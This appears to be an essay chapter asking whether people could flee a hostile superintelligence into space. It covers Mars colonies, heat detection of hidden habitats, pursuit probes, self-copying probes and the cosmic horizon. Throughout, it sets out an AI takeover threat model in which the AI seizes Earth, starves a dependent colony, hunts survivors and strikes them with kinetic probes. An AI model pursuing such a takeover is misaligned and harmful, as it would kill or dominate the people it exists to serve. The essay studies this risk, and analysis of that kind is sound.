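People who cannot hide on Earth might hope to leave it. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed this idea with Elon Musk at Musk's rocket factory. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) gives the best-sourced account of their conversation, partly in Hassabis's own words. Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

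In the New York Times version of the story, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis replied more sharply that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too.

Musk hasn't given up the idea. In 2023 he told Isaacson that, with AI coming, "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing," and that he was starting an AI company to help make AI safe. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he said consciousness might exist only on Earth and that people must do everything possible to preserve it. He didn't address Hassabis's objection in either remark.

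### Mars as a refuge

A colony on Mars would at first depend on Earth for almost everything. The air there is nearly all carbon dioxide, at less than 1% of Earth's air pressure, so settlers would live in sealed buildings and rely on pumps, filters and electronics made on Earth. Ships can make the trip cheaply only when the planets line up, which happens every 26 months according to Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026). A thousand settlers would need about 450 tonnes of dry food between launch windows, or about five loads for a ship carrying 100 tonnes. They could grow food instead, but would then need the same power plant and lamps as a refuge on a dark Earth.

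An AI that took over the Earth would also control the rockets that supply a space colony. If it had no interest in sending the next ship, the settlers would eventually run out of some part they couldn't make and die as a side effect, even if the AI never attacked them.

Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that in December Musk hoped to land SpaceX's Starship on Mars without a crew in five to six years. In February he had turned the company toward building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than 10 years, while one on Mars would take more than 20. His target dates tend to slip. The World of Weird Things blog post *musk's fear of “woke a.i.” might have killed his martian dreams* (2025) lists 2021, 2024, 2026 and 2030 among his past targets for putting people on Mars.

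Starship has reached orbit, but *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) notes that it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars. SpaceX hoped to return both the ship and its booster to the launch site on a test flight in November. The booster exploded on splashdown, according to *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base* (Barker, 2026). If Christiano is even roughly right to fear a takeover within three years, a self-sufficient city on Mars would come far too late.

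In *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, Jim Cantrell, an early member of the SpaceX team, told Zimmerman (2026) that robots would build the settlement before any people arrived, and that satellites would do the robots' computing. If so, AI would already be on Mars when people got there, running the machines that supplied their air.

### Getting away

To escape for good, people would have to go much farther than Mars. They would have to leave before the AI could stop them and then avoid being found. If the AI did find them, they would have to outrun it forever or hope that it left them alone.

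Leaving in time would be very hard. Voyager 1, the fastest craft now on its way out of the solar system, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilization could spread to other galaxies, estimate that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 5,000-tonne ship would have a kinetic energy of

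½mv² = ½ × (5 × 10⁶ kg) × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ joules

Humanity uses that much energy in about three and a half years. The engine would waste additional energy, and the ship would also need fuel to slow down at its destination. People would have to build all this before an AI takeover, but an industry already run by AI is the most likely to be able to build it soon.

### Heat against a cold sky

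Warm objects are easy to see in space because the background is so cold. A surface at 290 kelvins radiates about 400 watts per square meter, mostly as infrared, or roughly 100 million times as much as the same area of empty sky. Insulation can't hide a habitat for long, because the habitat's heat has to escape, just as it does from a refuge on Earth.

By a rough calculation, the James Webb Space Telescope, pointed at the right spot, would need about three hours to detect a habitat at the distance of Uranus that gave off 30 megawatts of heat, the same as the refuge for 1,000 people. One telescope would take about 20,000 years to search the whole sky that way, but an AI with factories across the solar system could build a million telescopes, which could do it in a week.

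Engines are much brighter than habitats. To accelerate the 5,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed in ten years, an engine would have to deliver an average of 7 trillion watts, about a third of the power humanity uses. If only 1% of that escaped as heat, the ship would give off more than 2,000 times as much heat as the habitat, and the same telescope could see it from almost 50 times farther away. The ship would fade once the engine stopped, but an AI that had watched it accelerate could use its speed and direction to work out where it would be decades later.

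Fugitives could make themselves harder to see by spreading their heat over huge radiators, or by aiming it away from the AI's telescopes if they knew where all of them were. They might do better to stay in the solar system and hide inside an asteroid. An asteroid 10 kilometers across in the main belt absorbs about 15 billion watts of sunlight and gives it off as heat, so a habitat buried inside would make it only 0.2% brighter. But asteroids are among the first things that an expanding AI would mine.

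### Outrunning a pursuer

Suppose a ship leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, and 50 years later the AI sends a probe after it at half the speed of light. The ship is 5 light-years away by then, and the probe closes the gap by 0.4 light-years every year. It catches the ship after 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 years, at a distance of 6.25 light-years from the Earth. In general, if the ship's speed is u, the probe's speed is v and the head start is T years, the chase lasts

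t = uT ÷ (v − u)

years. The table applies this to a probe at half the speed of light.

| Ship's speed, as a share of light speed | Head start | Length of the chase | Distance from Earth at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 light-years |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 250 years | 125 light-years |
| 40% | 50 years | 200 years | 100 light-years |
| 49% | 50 years | 2,450 years | 1,225 light-years |

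Speed helps people fleeing Earth by ship far more than an early start. But a probe sent after them would probably be faster, because it wouldn't have to carry people, food or air. If it was meant to destroy the ship, it wouldn't need to slow down either. A one-kilogram probe would hit with the energy of a 2-megaton bomb.

The ship might swerve, but the probe could steer toward its heat.

An indifferent AI would have no reason to chase anyone unless it worried, as Soares suggests, that survivors might build a rival superintelligence. In that case, the chase would take only a tiny share of its energy. Accelerating a kilogram to half the speed of light takes, in principle, as much energy as humanity uses in 12 minutes.

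### Self-copying probes

Fugitives could run into the AI's expansion even if nobody was chasing them. A *self-copying probe*, also called a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that mines the place where it lands and builds more probes from the material. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how such probes could reach every galaxy that is still within range:

1. Robots take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The first collectors power the removal of more material, so the work speeds up as it goes. It takes 31 years in all.
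2. Magnetic launchers or lasers fire the probes straight at distant galaxies. The probes then need fuel only for braking.
3. Each probe that arrives copies itself, builds another swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the self-copying part of a space probe, including its AI, weighs 30 grams. Nobody can build such a device, but the paper gives the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns.

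| Speed, as a share of light speed | Fuel for braking | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

They count only bright galaxies, which is mainly why their largest figure is well below Ord's 20 billion. At 99% of light speed, hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as much large dust, getting beyond our own small group of galaxies would be hard. If the copying machinery weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the swarm would need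 about 900 to 11,000 years to power the launches, still very little time for a project of this size.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) objects that probes would face many dangers, as living species do, and so might spread much less widely than simple exponential growth suggests. This objection is weaker against Armstrong and Sandberg's probes than against ones that hop from star to star over thousands of generations. Theirs reach nearly every star in two or three generations, so an AI that expected 90% of them to fail could compensate by launching ten times as many.

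A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 2,000 years, so the AI could begin its expansion nearly 8,000 years after the ship left and still get there first.

Slower expansion would give people more room to escape. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for probes to fill our galaxy. At the slow end, the frontier would advance at around 0.03% of the speed of light, and the ship could stay ahead of it all the way across the galaxy.

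Nobody has seen an alien probe, which is a small piece of evidence that people could escape an AI by fleeing into space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes traveling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps we see none because technological civilizations are extremely rare. But spreading between the stars may also be harder than it looks on paper, and in that case an AI might find it hard too.

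### Beyond the cosmic horizon

Physics allows one permanent escape in principle. Anyone leaving the Earth now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but fewer galaxies remain reachable as the universe expands. People who left early enough could therefore reach a galaxy near the limit that a pursuer leaving later could never reach.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a head start of 50 years would give the fugitives only about 150 galaxies that the AI could not reach. They would also have to fly almost exactly as fast as the AI. If they were slower by more than three parts in a billion (50 years divided by 16.5 billion), the AI could reach everything that they could.

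The trip would also be extremely long, because the expansion of space almost cancels a ship's progress near the edge. By a rough calculation, even light would take more than 300 billion years to reach any of those 150 galaxies. Time passes more slowly aboard a very fast ship, but Ord thinks journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Accelerating a 5,000-tonne ship to 99% of light speed would take, in principle, more than 4,000 years' worth of humanity's present energy use. The Sun emits that much energy in less than a hundredth of a second, but people would have to collect it before an AI takeover.

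A much longer lead would help. If the AI stayed at home for 100 million years, about 2% of the reachable galaxies, or some 400 million, would move out of its reach. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that fugitives could escape by secrecy, leaving so fast that the rulers learned their direction too late to catch them, or by sending out too many ships to chase. They think secrecy would work best for a civilization already spread over several stars. But they point out that rulers who wanted to prevent this could send "police probes" to most of the universe first. An AI that wanted resources would send probes to those galaxies anyway.

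People who stayed hidden in another group of galaxies might eventually be safe without fleeing any farther. Ord calculates that in roughly 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have cut each group off from all the others, so a disaster in one could no longer spread to another. If the expansion stopped accelerating, though, a pursuer might have unlimited time to reach them.

### The hope that the AI leaves

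Perhaps people won't have to leave the Earth, because the AI will leave instead. Space has far more energy and material than the Earth, and an AI doesn't need air. It wouldn't need much of the Sun's light to send probes to other galaxies. A swarm of solar collectors that caught 1% of the light could power Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch in 25 days. People would barely notice the swarm if it didn't pass between the Earth and the Sun.

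An AI can expand into space without leaving the Earth, because a program can copy itself to Mercury and keep running here. If it has a use for matter and energy everywhere, it has a use for them on the Earth too. It would also have a reason not to leave entirely, since the people left behind might build a rival AI.

An AI might still leave the Earth alone if it cared slightly about people, because starting later would lose it very little. It might also do so if its goal concerned something far away and it didn't see us as a threat. An AI could have such goals, but the size of space doesn't make them more likely.

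### What a colony could still do

A self-sufficient colony would be good protection against disasters that stay on Earth. The voyage to Mars takes six months or more, so most infections would become apparent before the ship arrived, and fallout from a nuclear war couldn't get there. Anders Sandberg told the podcast 80,000 Hours that civilizations probably collapse from bad luck rather than old age, and that the best defense is to have several copies. If one collapsed, the others could resettle its territory. A colony might resettle Earth after a failed takeover, if an AI had released a pandemic there and then broken down.

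Unlike a local accident, a superintelligence built in one settlement can travel to the others. Suppose there are ten settlements, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wiped out by a local accident. The chance of losing all ten is about one in 10 trillion. If each instead has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that would destroy all ten, the chance of losing them all is about 40%. Adding settlements therefore makes humanity much safer from local accidents but much less safe from AI.

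Distance would also make any agreement not to build such an AI harder to enforce. Inspectors would need months to reach Mars, and Sandberg warned in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate. A small outpost that imported its computers from Earth would add little risk, because it couldn't build an advanced AI alone. The risk would grow as the colony learned to make its own chips and power plants, which it would have to do before it could survive without Earth.
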